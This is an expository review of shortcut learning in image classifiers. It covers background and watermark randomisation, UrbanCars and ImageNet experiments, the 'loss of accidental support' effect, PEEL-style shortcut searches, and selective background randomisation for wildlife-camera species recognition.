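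*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a feature as spurious if it isn't relevant to the task, wherever it appears in the image. A mask only marks each pixel as object or background, so it doesn't show which features are relevant. A pixel on a goose's wing contributes to the bird's colour, texture and outline at once, so no choice of pixels could keep the wing's outline and leave out its colour.

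A cue is easier to remove when it comes from something the object wears. If all the corgis in a training set wear red collars, a mask of the whole dog will usually include the collar, which then appears in every new scene. A second mask could mark the collar for removal, but someone would have to notice the problem first. The same applies to a watermark printed across the object.

Colour and texture require a different kind of edit, such as recolouring the object at random, which can easily remove a core feature. A cheetah without its spots, still labelled "cheetah", would be a false accept. The risk also depends on the field. Burgert and colleagues found that networks relied most on colour for medical images, more on texture for satellite and aerial images, and mostly on shape for everyday photographs. Random recolouring might therefore be fairly harmless for pickup trucks but remove much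 of the useful information from a medical image.

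## Why removing the background cue can strengthen another

Background randomisation leaves a watermark across the object intact, so the watermark predicts the label as well as before. Removing the background cue may make such a shortcut more harmful, because the network then has fewer other cues to counteract it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) argued that methods for removing one shortcut often strengthen another.

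Some of the reported effects depend on a handful of test images, but others are large. Alavi later explained many of the large ones with the linear model of shortcuts. In that model, removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on some kinds of image, but never on the kind with the lowest accuracy.

### Cars with two shortcuts

Waterbirds has only one built-in shortcut, so it can't show one shortcut taking over from another. Li and colleagues therefore built UrbanCars, which has two. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a smaller object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. Urban scenes include alleys and crosswalks, while country scenes include forest roads and desert roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects include cows, horses and sheep.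 The smaller object serves as a co-occurring object, which is something that often appears in photographs with the main object but isn't part of it.

In the 8,000 training images, the scene and the smaller object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the scene matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 images. In the test set, all the combinations are equally common.

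Li and colleagues measure accuracy on images mixed in the same proportions as in training, then report how far it drops when only the scene is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. These drops differ from the background gap on ImageNet-9, which compares accuracy on two sets of pasted images.

Chang and colleagues' augmentation adds images with the background replaced and others with the main object removed. It changed the object gap from −11.2 to +0.4 points and the scene gap from −15.3 to −16.0. The table gives the accuracies behind these gaps and the accuracies for CutMix, a general augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

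| Training | Same mixture as in training | Only scene misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Chang and colleagues | 96.8 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 77.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 10.1 |

Li and colleagues interpret the wider scene gap as a stronger background shortcut, but the change is tiny. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on images where only the scene is misleading, which is about four of 250 test images, averaged over six runs. It rose by 49 points on images where both cues are misleading.

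The version of the augmentation tested replaced everything outside the car's rectangle with noise, which removed both shortcuts, the scene and the smaller object. It is unclear why the network then stopped using the object but not the scene. Background randomisation with a good mask would also replace both, because the mask covers only the car. If the mask includes a co-occurring object, that object stays in the image and remains available as a shortcut.

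CutMix is a much better example of a strengthened shortcut. Accuracy fell by 31 points on images where only the scene was misleading, and it also fell on images where both cues were misleading. Li and colleagues attribute this to how CutMix sets its labels. If the pasted rectangle fills 30% of the picture, the label becomes 30% the pasted image's class and 70% the original's. This teaches the network to weigh classes by area, and the background usually takes up the most area. CutMix also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 73.9% to 47.4%.

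### A watermark that suggests "carton"

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle with the name of a carton factory or one of its employees, but those in the validation set have none. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

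ImageNet-W, a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a see-through line of Chinese characters across every picture, was made to measure the effect. On it, the ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, an increase called the carton gap, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

The overall drop is a less direct measure of this shortcut. Across all the watermarked images, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so most of the 26.7-point drop probably comes from other mistakes. The size of the drop also depends on the text, as a line of simpler Chinese characters caused a drop of only 6.1 points in the same network.

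Much larger training sets did not solve the problem. Several CLIP models, used without further training, still recognised cartons 12 to 16 percentage points more often when the watermark was present. Li and colleagues found watermarked carton images in LAION, a dataset collected from the web and used to train some of these models.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) found ImageNet classes in which many images lead several models to rely on cues other than the object. It names watermarks and background artefacts as common sources. Its method removes one of the 196 small squares that make up an image, measures how much the model's confidence drops, and repeats this for every square. It then compares the squares outside the rectangle drawn around the object with those inside. A watermark across a carton lies inside the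 rectangle, so the method would count it as part of the carton, and a mask of the carton would include it too.

### Did background edits strengthen the watermark?

When a program cuts out a watermarked carton and pastes it onto a new background, the watermark goes with it. Li and colleagues therefore expected background edits to make a network rely more on the watermark. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on a mixture of edited and unedited images. The repainted pictures in the table are ImageNet photographs redone in the textures of paintings.

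| Edits used to train the last layer | Ordinary accuracy | Background gap | Drop with watermark | Carton gap | Drop on repainted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.39 | 5.19 | 25.40 | 30 | 69.43 |
| Background | 76.03 | 4.67 | 25.01 | 36 | 68.41 |
| Texture | 75.94 | 5.66 | 25.93 | 36 | 63.99 |
| Watermark | 76.32 | 5.34 | 5.78 | 14 | 69.31 |

The background edits reduced the background gap, but the carton gap grew by six points to 36. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the watermark shortcut had become stronger. But ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so six points is only three images. Augmentations that target no particular shortcut gave carton gaps of 30 to 38 points in the same test, so a gap of 36 isn't unusual.

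The drop over all classes is much less noisy because it is measured on 50,000 images, and it became slightly smaller. It shrank only because accuracy on clean pictures fell, while accuracy on watermarked pictures was 51.0% both with and without the background edits. The drop on repainted pictures, by contrast, shrank because accuracy on those pictures rose from about 7.0% to 7.6%. Results on another test of texture, which uses artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, also improved slightly.

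This experiment gives little reason to think that the background edits strengthened the watermark shortcut, but it isn't strong evidence against the idea either. The edits reduced the background gap by only half a point, and a network that still uses the background is less likely to switch to another cue.

RobustViT gives a somewhat better hint. It trains a vision transformer to concentrate on the object's mask, without editing the images. This narrowed the background gap from 5.4 to 5.0 points, but accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.0% on watermarked images and by about half as much on clean ones.

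### Loss of accidental support

Alavi explains how removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even if the network does not rely more on the other shortcuts. In the linear model, the classifier's score is the sum of the saliences that agree with the label minus the sum of those that disagree, and the classifier is right when this score is positive.

Suppose the saliences are 2 for the object, 3 for the background and 2.5 for a watermark. If only the watermark is misleading, the score is $2 + 3 - 2.5 = 2.5$, and the classifier is right. Randomising the background removes its term, so the score becomes $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$, and the classifier is wrong.

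| Image | Original training | Background randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither misleads | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only background misleads | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only watermark misleads | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both mislead | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The watermark's salience is 2.5 throughout. The original classifier got the third kind of image right only because the background happened to indicate the correct class and outweighed the watermark, which indicated the wrong one. Alavi calls the disappearance of this help "loss of accidental support".

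Randomising a shortcut of salience $s$ lowers the score by $s$ on every image where that shortcut was helping. The answer therefore changes from right to wrong exactly when the old score was above zero but no greater than $s$. Here the old score was 2.5 and the background's salience was 3, so the classifier fails.

On the hardest images, where every shortcut that hasn't been randomised misleads, randomising another one can only raise the score, because its salience is no longer subtracted. In the example, randomising the background raises the score from −3.5 to −0.5. The classifier still gets these images wrong, so worst-group accuracy stays at zero, and the classifier now fails on two kinds of image instead of one. If the four kinds were equally common, randomising the background alone would cut accuracy from 75% to 50%. Randomising the watermark as well would raise it to 100%.

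In Alavi's simulations with three shortcuts, editing every training image led to 98.4% of the predicted failures. Editing only half the images led to 35%, because the background kept some of its salience and continued to support the right answer.

### The same pattern in UrbanCars

The largest effects that Li and colleagues measured are also consistent with a loss of accidental support. They gave four methods labels for the smaller object but none for the scene. Two of the methods were Group DRO and DFR. The other two were domain-independent training, which uses a separate output layer for each kind of smaller object, and subsampling, which discards images until all the labelled groups are the same size.

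None of these methods edits images, but all are designed to make the object useless for predicting the car. The table shows accuracy when the scene is misleading.

| Training | Only scene misleads | Scene and object mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.2 | 28.8 |
| Group DRO | 64.3 | 40.8 |
| Domain-independent | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Subsampling | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| DFR | 78.3 | 32.5 |

Every method lowered accuracy in the first column and raised it in the second. With domain-independent training and subsampling, the two columns are almost equal, as the theory predicts for a network that no longer uses the object. Such a network would classify a pickup truck in an alley equally well whether a cow or a fire hydrant was beside it.

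Subsampling did badly in both columns, perhaps partly because it left only about 800 of the 8,000 training images, which would make the cars themselves harder to learn.

CutMix doesn't fit this explanation, because it also lowered accuracy when both cues misled. In the linear model, covering a shortcut can't lower that accuracy. CutMix seems to have made the network rely more on the scene, a different problem that needs a different remedy. Accuracy when every shortcut misleads can help distinguish the two problems. If it rises while accuracy on another group falls, loss of accidental support is a likely cause.

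### Birds with a background and a watermark

Alavi tested the explanation with background randomisation itself, on the version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. The background matched the label in 95% of the training images, and the semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark matched it in 90%.

Randomising only the backgrounds lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark and a helpful scene from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising only the watermarks lowered accuracy on images with a misleading scene and a helpful watermark from 91.9% to 86.2%. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with only the backgrounds randomised, and to 85.8% with only the watermarks randomised. Randomising both raised it to 98.2%.

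After background randomisation, the network scored 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading and 93.4% when both cues were, so it no longer mattered whether the background matched the bird. The drops in accuracy are much smaller than in the worked example because this network could recognise most birds without either cue. It had relied on the background to outweigh the watermark only for the harder birds.

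Covering the background alone usually helps more than it hurts here. It raises accuracy by 26.9 points on images where both shortcuts mislead and lowers it by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark does. Even ignoring its gains on other images, it raises overall accuracy if there is more than one image of the first kind for every seven of the second. Covering both shortcuts avoids this trade-off almost entirely, though accuracy on images like those in training fell slightly, from 98.9% to 98.5%.

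Larger networks relied less on the two shortcuts but still used them. Across six pretrained networks, worst-group accuracy with ordinary training ranged from 54.7% for a ResNet-18 to 85.4% for a large CLIP model. With both shortcuts covered, all six scored between 97.1% and 99.4%.

### When the core feature is weak

The losses are far greater when a network can barely recognise the object. In the cat-and-dog experiment with four artificial marks, Alavi found that accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when a newly randomised mark had been helping the network and another mark, not yet randomised, was misleading it.

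A version with eight marks tested whether a network that learns to ignore some shortcuts also learns to ignore others. Training randomised four of the marks and left the other four unchanged. On images where only some of the unchanged marks were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy dropped significantly for 11 of the 15 combinations of misleading marks and rose for none. The network had not learned to ignore marks in general, and it no longer used the four randomised marks, which had previously outweighed the misleading ones.

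Networks can also start relying on a shortcut they had hardly used before. In one run with four marks, the ordinarily trained network barely used the faint stripes, and changing them moved its score by only 0.08 on average. When training randomised the other three marks, the same change moved the score by 2.97. The effect of the stripes themselves grew, beyond any loss of support, so testing only the original network can miss a shortcut that will matter later.

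### Covering several shortcuts at once

The obvious remedy is to randomise all the known shortcuts together, as in the bird experiment. This is easy if a program can change each one separately, but some edits interfere with each other. For example, Li and colleagues noticed that repainting a photograph in another texture can make a faint watermark stand out more.

The proposed solution, Last Layer Ensemble, handles each kind of edit separately. Most of the network is shared, but it has several last layers. One is trained on unedited images, and each of the others is trained on images with one kind of edit, such as new backgrounds or added watermarks. A small classifier also learns to predict which kind of edit an image has had. For a new photograph, the system combines the answers from all the last layers, giving more weight to those trained on images that resemble it.

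On UrbanCars, this method was 94.6% accurate when only the scene was misleading, 94.0% when only the object was, and 90.8% when both were. Ordinary training was 28.4% accurate when both were misleading. On the training mixture, the method's accuracy was 96.7%, about a point lower than with ordinary training. These results required training the whole network. When Li and colleagues froze the shared part, accuracy with both cues misleading was only 54.0%.

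The weights given to the layers probably matter a great deal. To change the scene, the program pastes a car onto a background from the other class. With two classes, the layer for these images is therefore trained on urban cars mostly in country scenes and could learn the usual correlation in reverse, which the other layers have to balance.

The results on ImageNet help to separate the benefit of covering several shortcuts from the benefit of using several layers:

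| Method | Drop with watermark | Carton gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary last layer | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 |
| One last layer trained on all the edits | 6.7 | 18 | 5.1 |
| Several layers, equal weights | 17.8 | 36 | 4.8 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 3.8 |

A single layer trained on all the edits gave most of the improvement on watermarks but almost none on backgrounds. Separate layers with predicted weights improved results on both. When the layers were weighted equally, much of the protection against watermarks disappeared, presumably because the layers not trained on watermark edits had too much influence.

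Last Layer Ensemble needs a list of the shortcuts and a program that can edit each of them. Li and colleagues warn that the method may strengthen any shortcut missing from the list.

### Searching for the remaining shortcuts

Alavi proposes a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn) for working out which shortcuts a network uses. It starts from an ordinarily trained network and a list of possible edits, then repeats four steps:

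1. Apply each edit to a sample of images.
2. Measure how much it changes the network's score, compared with harmless edits such as flipping the image or slightly changing its colours.
3. Check a sample of the influential edits for false accepts, and drop any type of edit that changes the object too often.
4. Retrain the network with all the remaining influential shortcuts randomised together.

The procedure stops when no new edit changes the score more than harmless edits do. Repeating the search matters because, as the faint stripes showed, a shortcut may become influential only after others have been removed.

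On UrbanCars, swapping the scene changed the score by about 5 on average and swapping the smaller object by about 4.5, while no harmless edit changed it by more than 1.8. PEEL therefore randomised both. Afterwards, the share of the network's answers that changed fell from 22.9% to 1.0% for scene swaps and from 18.0% to 0.3% for object swaps.

PEEL measures changes in the score because a shortcut can have a lot of influence without changing the answer. Suppose the object has a salience of 1 and two shortcuts have saliences of 0.8 each. When all three agree, the score is 2.6. Reversing one shortcut lowers the score to 1.0, which leaves the answer the same, and reversing both lowers it to −0.6, which changes the answer. In the experiment with eight marks, a search based on changed answers found nothing in three of five runs. The search based on scores found all eight marks in every run, and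 worst-group accuracy reached 71.2%.

The next table gives Alavi's results on a rebuilt version of UrbanCars. JTT ("just train twice") trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. The worst-group column counts each type of car separately, so it can be lower than the figures beside it.

| Training | Same mixture as in training | Only scene misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead | Worst group |
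|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 37.1 | 20.0 |
| JTT | 92.2 | 91.0 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 71.2 |
| Group DRO | 95.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| DFR | 94.2 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 86.9 |
| PEEL | 97.3 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 97.8 | 94.1 |

PEEL did best in every column except the first, where it lost 1.2 points. But it had a big advantage because the rebuilt dataset stores the car, scene and smaller object separately, which allows perfect edits. Group DRO and DFR had labels for both shortcuts but no edited images.

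JTT is another example of the loss of accidental support. It did well when only the scene was misleading, but its accuracy with only a misleading object fell by 12.6 points, almost to its level when both cues were misleading.

### Using the model's mistakes

JTT's results also depend on how long the first network trains before its mistakes are collected. Li and colleagues found that after one pass through the UrbanCars training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the scene in 82.6% of validation images and the smaller object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The one-pass network's mistakes therefore mostly reflect the scene shortcut, while the two-pass network's contain more evidence of the object shortcut. When JTT used the one-pass network, accuracy with only a misleading scene rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, but accuracy with only a misleading object fell from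 86.4% to 82.6%. When it used the two-pass network, accuracy fell to 71.3% with only a misleading scene and rose to 89.3% with only a misleading object.

Alavi's MD-PEEL, a mistake-driven version of PEEL, uses mistakes only to guess at possible shortcuts, then tests each guess by editing images. For each class, it compares images that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong with those it gets right most confidently. A vision-language model describes the images, and a language model turns the differences into guesses. For urban cars, the leading guesses in one run were that the difficult images more often showed rural landscapes and animals, the two misleading cues.

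With exact edits, MD-PEEL matched PEEL's worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on UrbanCars. On the bird images with two shortcuts, it reached 98.0%. In one bird run, it detected only the background in the first round, then detected the watermark in the second, after training with randomised backgrounds.

These results show that the system can pick the right shortcuts, but not that it could remove them unaided. The language model matched each guess to a ready-made edit from a library that included edits for the benchmarks' own shortcuts. UrbanCars also made the search easier because half of its validation images have a misleading scene, and such images might be rare in a real project.

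The first version of the statistical test was also too lenient. It classed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water scene with another, as important. Adding such placebos to the harmless edits fixed the problem, and the final choice of shortcuts stayed the same in all 11 runs.

MD-PEEL did much worse with an image generator than with ready-made edits. It averaged 72.0% on the worst group of UrbanCars, with individual runs between 64.8% and 76.8%. On the birds it averaged 78.9%, partly because none of the image editors tested could reliably add or remove a watermark.

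In one of the UrbanCars runs, a background edit produced the Whac-A-Mole effect by accident. The editor repainted everything around the car to change the background, but it changed the type of scene in only 28–43% of accepted edits, while changing the smaller object in about 70%. The object gap shrank from 10.1 to 2.8 points, while the scene gap grew from 8.3 to 12.1. The gap with both cues misleading still fell from 61.4 to 22.6.

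No search of this kind can identify the core feature from the training data alone. If one person labels images by the bird and another by the scene, they give opposite labels to every image where the two conflict, so a classifier's accuracies on those images under the two labellings must add up to 100%. Alavi leaves this judgement to a language model, which discards guesses about the object itself and keeps those about its surroundings. On celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the language model classed blond hair as part of the surroundings.

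## When the background carries useful information

Wild animals live in particular habitats, so the scene behind an animal is evidence about its species. Someone who sees a brown shape behind a bush can rule out most of the world's animals by knowing that the bush is in Kenya. The 2025 review *Context in object detection* points out that people use the surroundings to work out what a partly hidden object is. Full randomisation, which pastes objects onto scenes of every kind, trains a network to ignore this evidence. That is why accuracy on the original images fell from 95% to 90% in the earlier linear example.

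### How much a habitat adds

Suppose a camera on open savanna photographs 20 elands for every bongo, a forest antelope. If an animal's appearance and its habitat are independent evidence of its species, we can multiply the odds from each.

| Photograph | Odds from appearance alone | Odds with the habitat added |
|---|---|---|
| Clear eland | 200 to 1 for eland | 4,000 to 1 for eland |
| Blurred animal | even | 20 to 1 for eland |
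| Blurred bongo | 3 to 1 for bongo | about 7 to 1 for eland |
| Clear bongo | 200 to 1 for bongo | 10 to 1 for bongo |

The habitat determines the classifier's answer for the blurred animal but doesn't change it for either clear photograph. The answer for the blurred animal will usually be right. The classifier will mistake a blurred bongo for an eland, but bongos are rare on this savanna, so using the habitat gains more correct answers than it loses.

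Unclear photographs are common in practice. Gao and colleagues give examples from iWildCam, a public collection of wildlife-camera pictures. In these examples, the animal is so distant, dark or well camouflaged that even a person might not make it out.

### Images that need their background

Xiao and colleagues estimated how often an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 needed the background to classify ImageNet-9 images correctly. For about 35% of the test images, the network classified the original photograph correctly but got the same object wrong on a random background. The original background caused the network to misclassify an object it could otherwise recognise in only about 3% of images.

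The 35% probably overstates the value of backgrounds, because pasting also makes objects harder to recognise. Compared with the original images, pasting objects onto backgrounds that suited them lowered this network's accuracy by more than a third as much as pasting them onto random ones.

The figure also comes from one trained network, and a different network might not need the background for the same images. The Mixed-Rand network lost about 13 points on unaltered photographs, but the earlier comparison with Mixed-Same training suggests that only about 2 of these came from losing the background cue. A network that can't use the background in training apparently learns to recognise many of the objects that the ordinary network needed the background to recognise.

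ImageNet-9 is a favourable case, though, because it has nine broad classes and mostly clear objects. Results on it are weak evidence of how well a model can tell apart 182 kinds of animal at night.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports similar reliance on context in newer tests. Removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points across models. Given only the background, six representative models named the right class 13.3% of the time on average. When they were wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. A background can therefore narrow the possibilities without identifying the object, which helps when the object is unclear.

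### Separating the habitat from the camera's trees

Gao and colleagues argue that a network should ignore some parts of the background and use others. A wildlife camera stays in one place, so all its pictures have nearly the same background. That background shows the habitat, but also accidental details, such as whether there are two trees or three. They divide what an image contains into four kinds of feature:

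- **Object features** describe the animal. They predict the label and don't depend on the site.
- **Noise features**, such as the direction the animal is facing, predict nothing and don't depend on the site either.
- **Robust site features**, such as the habitat, differ between sites and help predict the label at new sites.
- **Spurious site features**, such as this camera's trees, differ between sites but don't help at new ones.

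Across all possible sites, the number of trees is unrelated to the species, but a small sample of sites will almost certainly show some link by chance. If the only cameras that photographed elephants happen to have three trees in view, three trees will predict "elephant", however many more pictures those cameras take. Breaking the link requires more sites or edited images.

Gao and colleagues therefore propose selective randomisation, which they call targeted augmentation. It replaces the spurious site features and keeps the robust ones.

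### The expected error at new sites

They compare the approaches in a linear model that predicts a number $y$ instead of a class:

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}} \cdot x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{robust}} \cdot \mu_{\text{robust}} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x_{\text{obj}}$ contains the object features, $\mu_{\text{robust}}$ describes the site's habitat, the two $\beta$s are weights, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The model never sees $\mu_{\text{robust}}$ directly. Each image gives only a noisy reading of it, together with the spurious features. The results use these further symbols:

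- $D$ is the number of training sites.
- $p_{\text{dom}}$ is the number of site-dependent features, and $p_{\text{robust}}$ is the number of those that describe the habitat.
- $\tau^2$ is the variance of a site-dependent feature's typical value between sites, and $\sigma^2$ is its variance between images from one site.
- $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ is the ratio of the two.
- $\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2$ is the sum of the squared habitat weights, which measures how much the habitat matters.

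The excess risk is the expected squared error at new sites minus that of the best possible linear model. All three results contain the same quantity,

$$K = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\,\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2}{1+\gamma^2},$$

which is the cost of ignoring the habitat completely. With unlimited images from each training site, the excess risks are:

| Training | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| No augmentation, if $D < p_{\text{dom}}$ | at least $K\left(1 - \dfrac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$ |
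| Full randomisation | exactly $K$ |
| Selective randomisation | at most $K\left(\dfrac{1}{D} + \dfrac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$ |

The last bound holds for any $r$ between 0 and 1, provided that $\gamma^2 > 1$ and $D > 2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$.

Suppose there are 100 training sites and 505 site-dependent features, of which 5 describe the habitat and 500 are accidental. Without augmentation, the factor multiplying $K$ is at least $1 - 100/505 = 0.80$, and with $\gamma^2 = 10$, the value in Gao and colleagues' simulations, the same formulas give about 0.80. Full randomisation raises the factor to 1, so in this theory it does worse than no augmentation.

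Ordinary training does badly because 100 sites are too few to tell which of the 505 features matter. Full randomisation avoids this problem by discarding all 505, so its error stays at $K$ however many sites there are. Selective randomisation leaves only five features to learn about. Its error bound applies only above slightly more than 100 sites in this example. With 200 sites, its error is at most about $0.06K$, compared with at least $0.60K$ for no augmentation and $K$ for full randomisation.

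### The test on wildlife cameras

Gao and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on iWildCam, using 129,809 pictures from 243 cameras, and tested it on pictures from cameras not used in training. About 48,000 of the training pictures contain no animal, so the researchers could paste animals onto real empty scenes without having to fill in gaps left by removed animals. They used existing networks to make the masks for cutting out the animals.

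The experiments tested three sources for the new background: any training camera, a camera that had also photographed the same species, and a camera in the same country. The scores are macro F1, which averages F1 over all classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

| Training | Familiar cameras | Unseen cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| General image edits (RandAugment) | 48.9 | 33.3 |
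| Any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Background from a camera that saw the species | 50.2 | 36.5 |
| Background from the same country | 49.3 | 36.7 |

Full randomisation gained 4.5 points on unseen cameras. Selecting backgrounds by species to keep the habitat added another 1.8, so most of the improvement came from changing the background at all.

The same-species rule deliberately breaks the earlier rule that the choice of background must not depend on the label. If only one camera ever photographed a species, the program can paste that species only onto empty scenes from that camera, and the trees in those scenes still predict the label. Choosing by country avoids this in most cases, but it requires locations, which were available for only about half of the cameras. The difference in score between choosing by species and choosing by country was well within the variation between runs.

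Sound recordings gave a similar result. Gao and colleagues pasted bird calls onto other recordings and varied the recording level to help a model identify birds from microphones not used in training. Macro F1 rose from 27.8 to 33.7 when the background recordings came from any region, and to 37.8 when they came from the same region as the call. The regions share almost no bird species, so background sounds such as local insects are strong evidence about the species.

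Selective randomisation also helped CLIP, a much larger model. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on iWildCam, the augmentation raised macro F1 on unseen cameras from 43.5 to 45.5. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the augmentation, since CLIP without augmentation beat the best ResNet-50 by about 7 points. *Connect Later* (2024) combined selective randomisation with further pretraining and scored 0.9 points higher than selective randomisation alone. CLIP still needs some training for this task, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that it scored low on iWildCam without any.

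### Why full randomisation still beat no augmentation

Full randomisation scored 4.5 points higher than no augmentation, although the theorem implies it should have done worse. The most likely reason is that the theorem assumes unlimited images from each site. Gao and colleagues also simulated the linear model with limited data. With 100,000 examples in total, the results matched the theorem. With only 5,000, full randomisation did better than no augmentation when there were few sites and worse when there were many.

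A model trained on few examples can easily fit accidental patterns in 500 irrelevant features, so removing those features helps more than losing the five useful ones hurts. iWildCam has far more than 5,000 pictures, but its roughly 82,000 animal pictures cover more than 180 species, or about 450 per species on average, and a deep network has to learn from pixels. iWildCam is therefore probably closer to the small simulation.

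The experiment also left some of the habitat in place. The program edited each picture with a probability that Gao and colleagues tuned between 50% and 90%, so at least a tenth of the animals kept their real surroundings, which the network could still learn from.

### Newer camera-trap systems

Many current systems remove most of the background before classification. A detector finds the animal, and a second network identifies the species from a crop around it. In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) found that, on a very large dataset, this improved macro F1 by around 25% over classifying whole images. Cropping also enlarges small animals, so the improvement doesn't show how much the background was harming performance.

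Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested such a system, DeepFaune-SSA, on pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that were independent of its training data. It named the species correctly in 90.1% of them, and accuracy was similar in savanna (89.4%), desert (91.3%) and woodland (89.7%). Fergus takes this as a sign that the system doesn't rely on the backgrounds of any one habitat. Two detectors that locate and name animals in a single step, trained on the same regional data, scored about 55%. But they missed the animal in about a quarter of the pictures, and DeepFaune-SSA also used a classifier pretrained on a very large image collection, so cropping explains only part of the difference.

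Knowing the location could have prevented some of DeepFaune-SSA's mistakes. It labelled 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 elands as bongos, although neither giant pangolins nor bongos occur in the test collections. These mistakes make up about 5% of its errors, so a list of local species would have helped only a little.

SpeciesNet, a global classifier that also works on cropped images, filters its answers by the country where the picture was taken. This keeps some of the information that a habitat provides, and users can change the country when they move the camera. In Fergus's test it scored only 53.0%, mainly because it often gave a broader label such as "mammal". When it did name a species, it was right 93.6% of the time.

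Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, gave their model, BioCLIP 2, a list of the species expected at each of 546 cameras and enlarged each crop by 50% to keep some of the surroundings. The model scored above 90% at 161 cameras but only 50–80% at another 162. Across 20 cameras, simple further training on each camera's own earlier pictures lowered average accuracy on later pictures from 75.8% to 53.2%, while a more careful method raised it to 82.2%. The researchers blame uneven numbers of pictures per species, and changes over time in both the scenery and the mix of animals. What a model learns about the surroundings can therefore go out of date even at a fixed camera.

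### When ignoring the habitat is worth the loss

Gao and colleagues argue that models don't need to recognise wild animals outside their habitats, such as elephants in Guatemala, because the animals stay in those habitats. They also argue that training for such extreme cases lowers accuracy on the common problem of recognising animals in images from a new camera in a familiar kind of place. Their results support them on that problem.

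But people also use models far from where the training pictures were taken. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report that the accuracy of a version of CLIP adapted to African wildlife pictures fell from 84.8% to 16.2% when it was tested on American ones. They attribute part of the drop to differences in backgrounds and lighting. The species also differ between the continents, so ignoring backgrounds would not have prevented the whole drop.

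An unusual scene can also be the most important one to classify correctly. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes how grey squirrels have displaced red squirrels across much of Britain, partly by carrying a virus that is usually fatal to reds. The first grey squirrel in a wood full of reds is an important find, and a model that has learned which woods have red squirrels would be more likely to miss it. The model could still have excellent average accuracy, because this mistake is rare.

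On iWildCam, full randomisation scored 1.8 points lower than selective randomisation, which seems a fairly small loss for protection against such mistakes. But the test used images from new cameras rather than animals in unexpected places, so it measured the loss but not the benefit.

Selective randomisation can also preserve the shortcut it is meant to remove. In Waterbirds without the exceptions, every waterbird appears on water. A program that pastes waterbirds only onto scenes where waterbirds have appeared would always choose water, so the network could keep relying on it. Whether water is a robust or a spurious feature depends on whether future waterbirds will also be on water, which the training images can't show.

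### Choosing between the two

The choice depends on how often unusual scenes will occur and how much mistakes on them cost. Let $u$ be the share of future images with an unusual scene, and let $c$ be how many times worse a mistake is on those images. If full randomisation loses $L$ points of accuracy on usual scenes and gains $G$ on unusual ones, it is the better choice when

$$u > \frac{L}{L + cG}.$$

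Xiao and colleagues' Mixed-Rand network lost 12.7 points on unaltered photographs and gained 22.3 on objects with a background from the wrong class. If all mistakes are equally bad, full randomisation is better overall once unusual scenes make up more than 36% of images. If a mistake on an unusual scene is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. Better cut-outs would lower it further. Compared with a network trained on pasted objects with matching backgrounds, the Mixed-Rand network loses 1.8 points and gains 25.7, which puts the threshold at about 6% even if all mistakes are equally bad. These figures are rough because the unusual scenes in this test were all pasted images.

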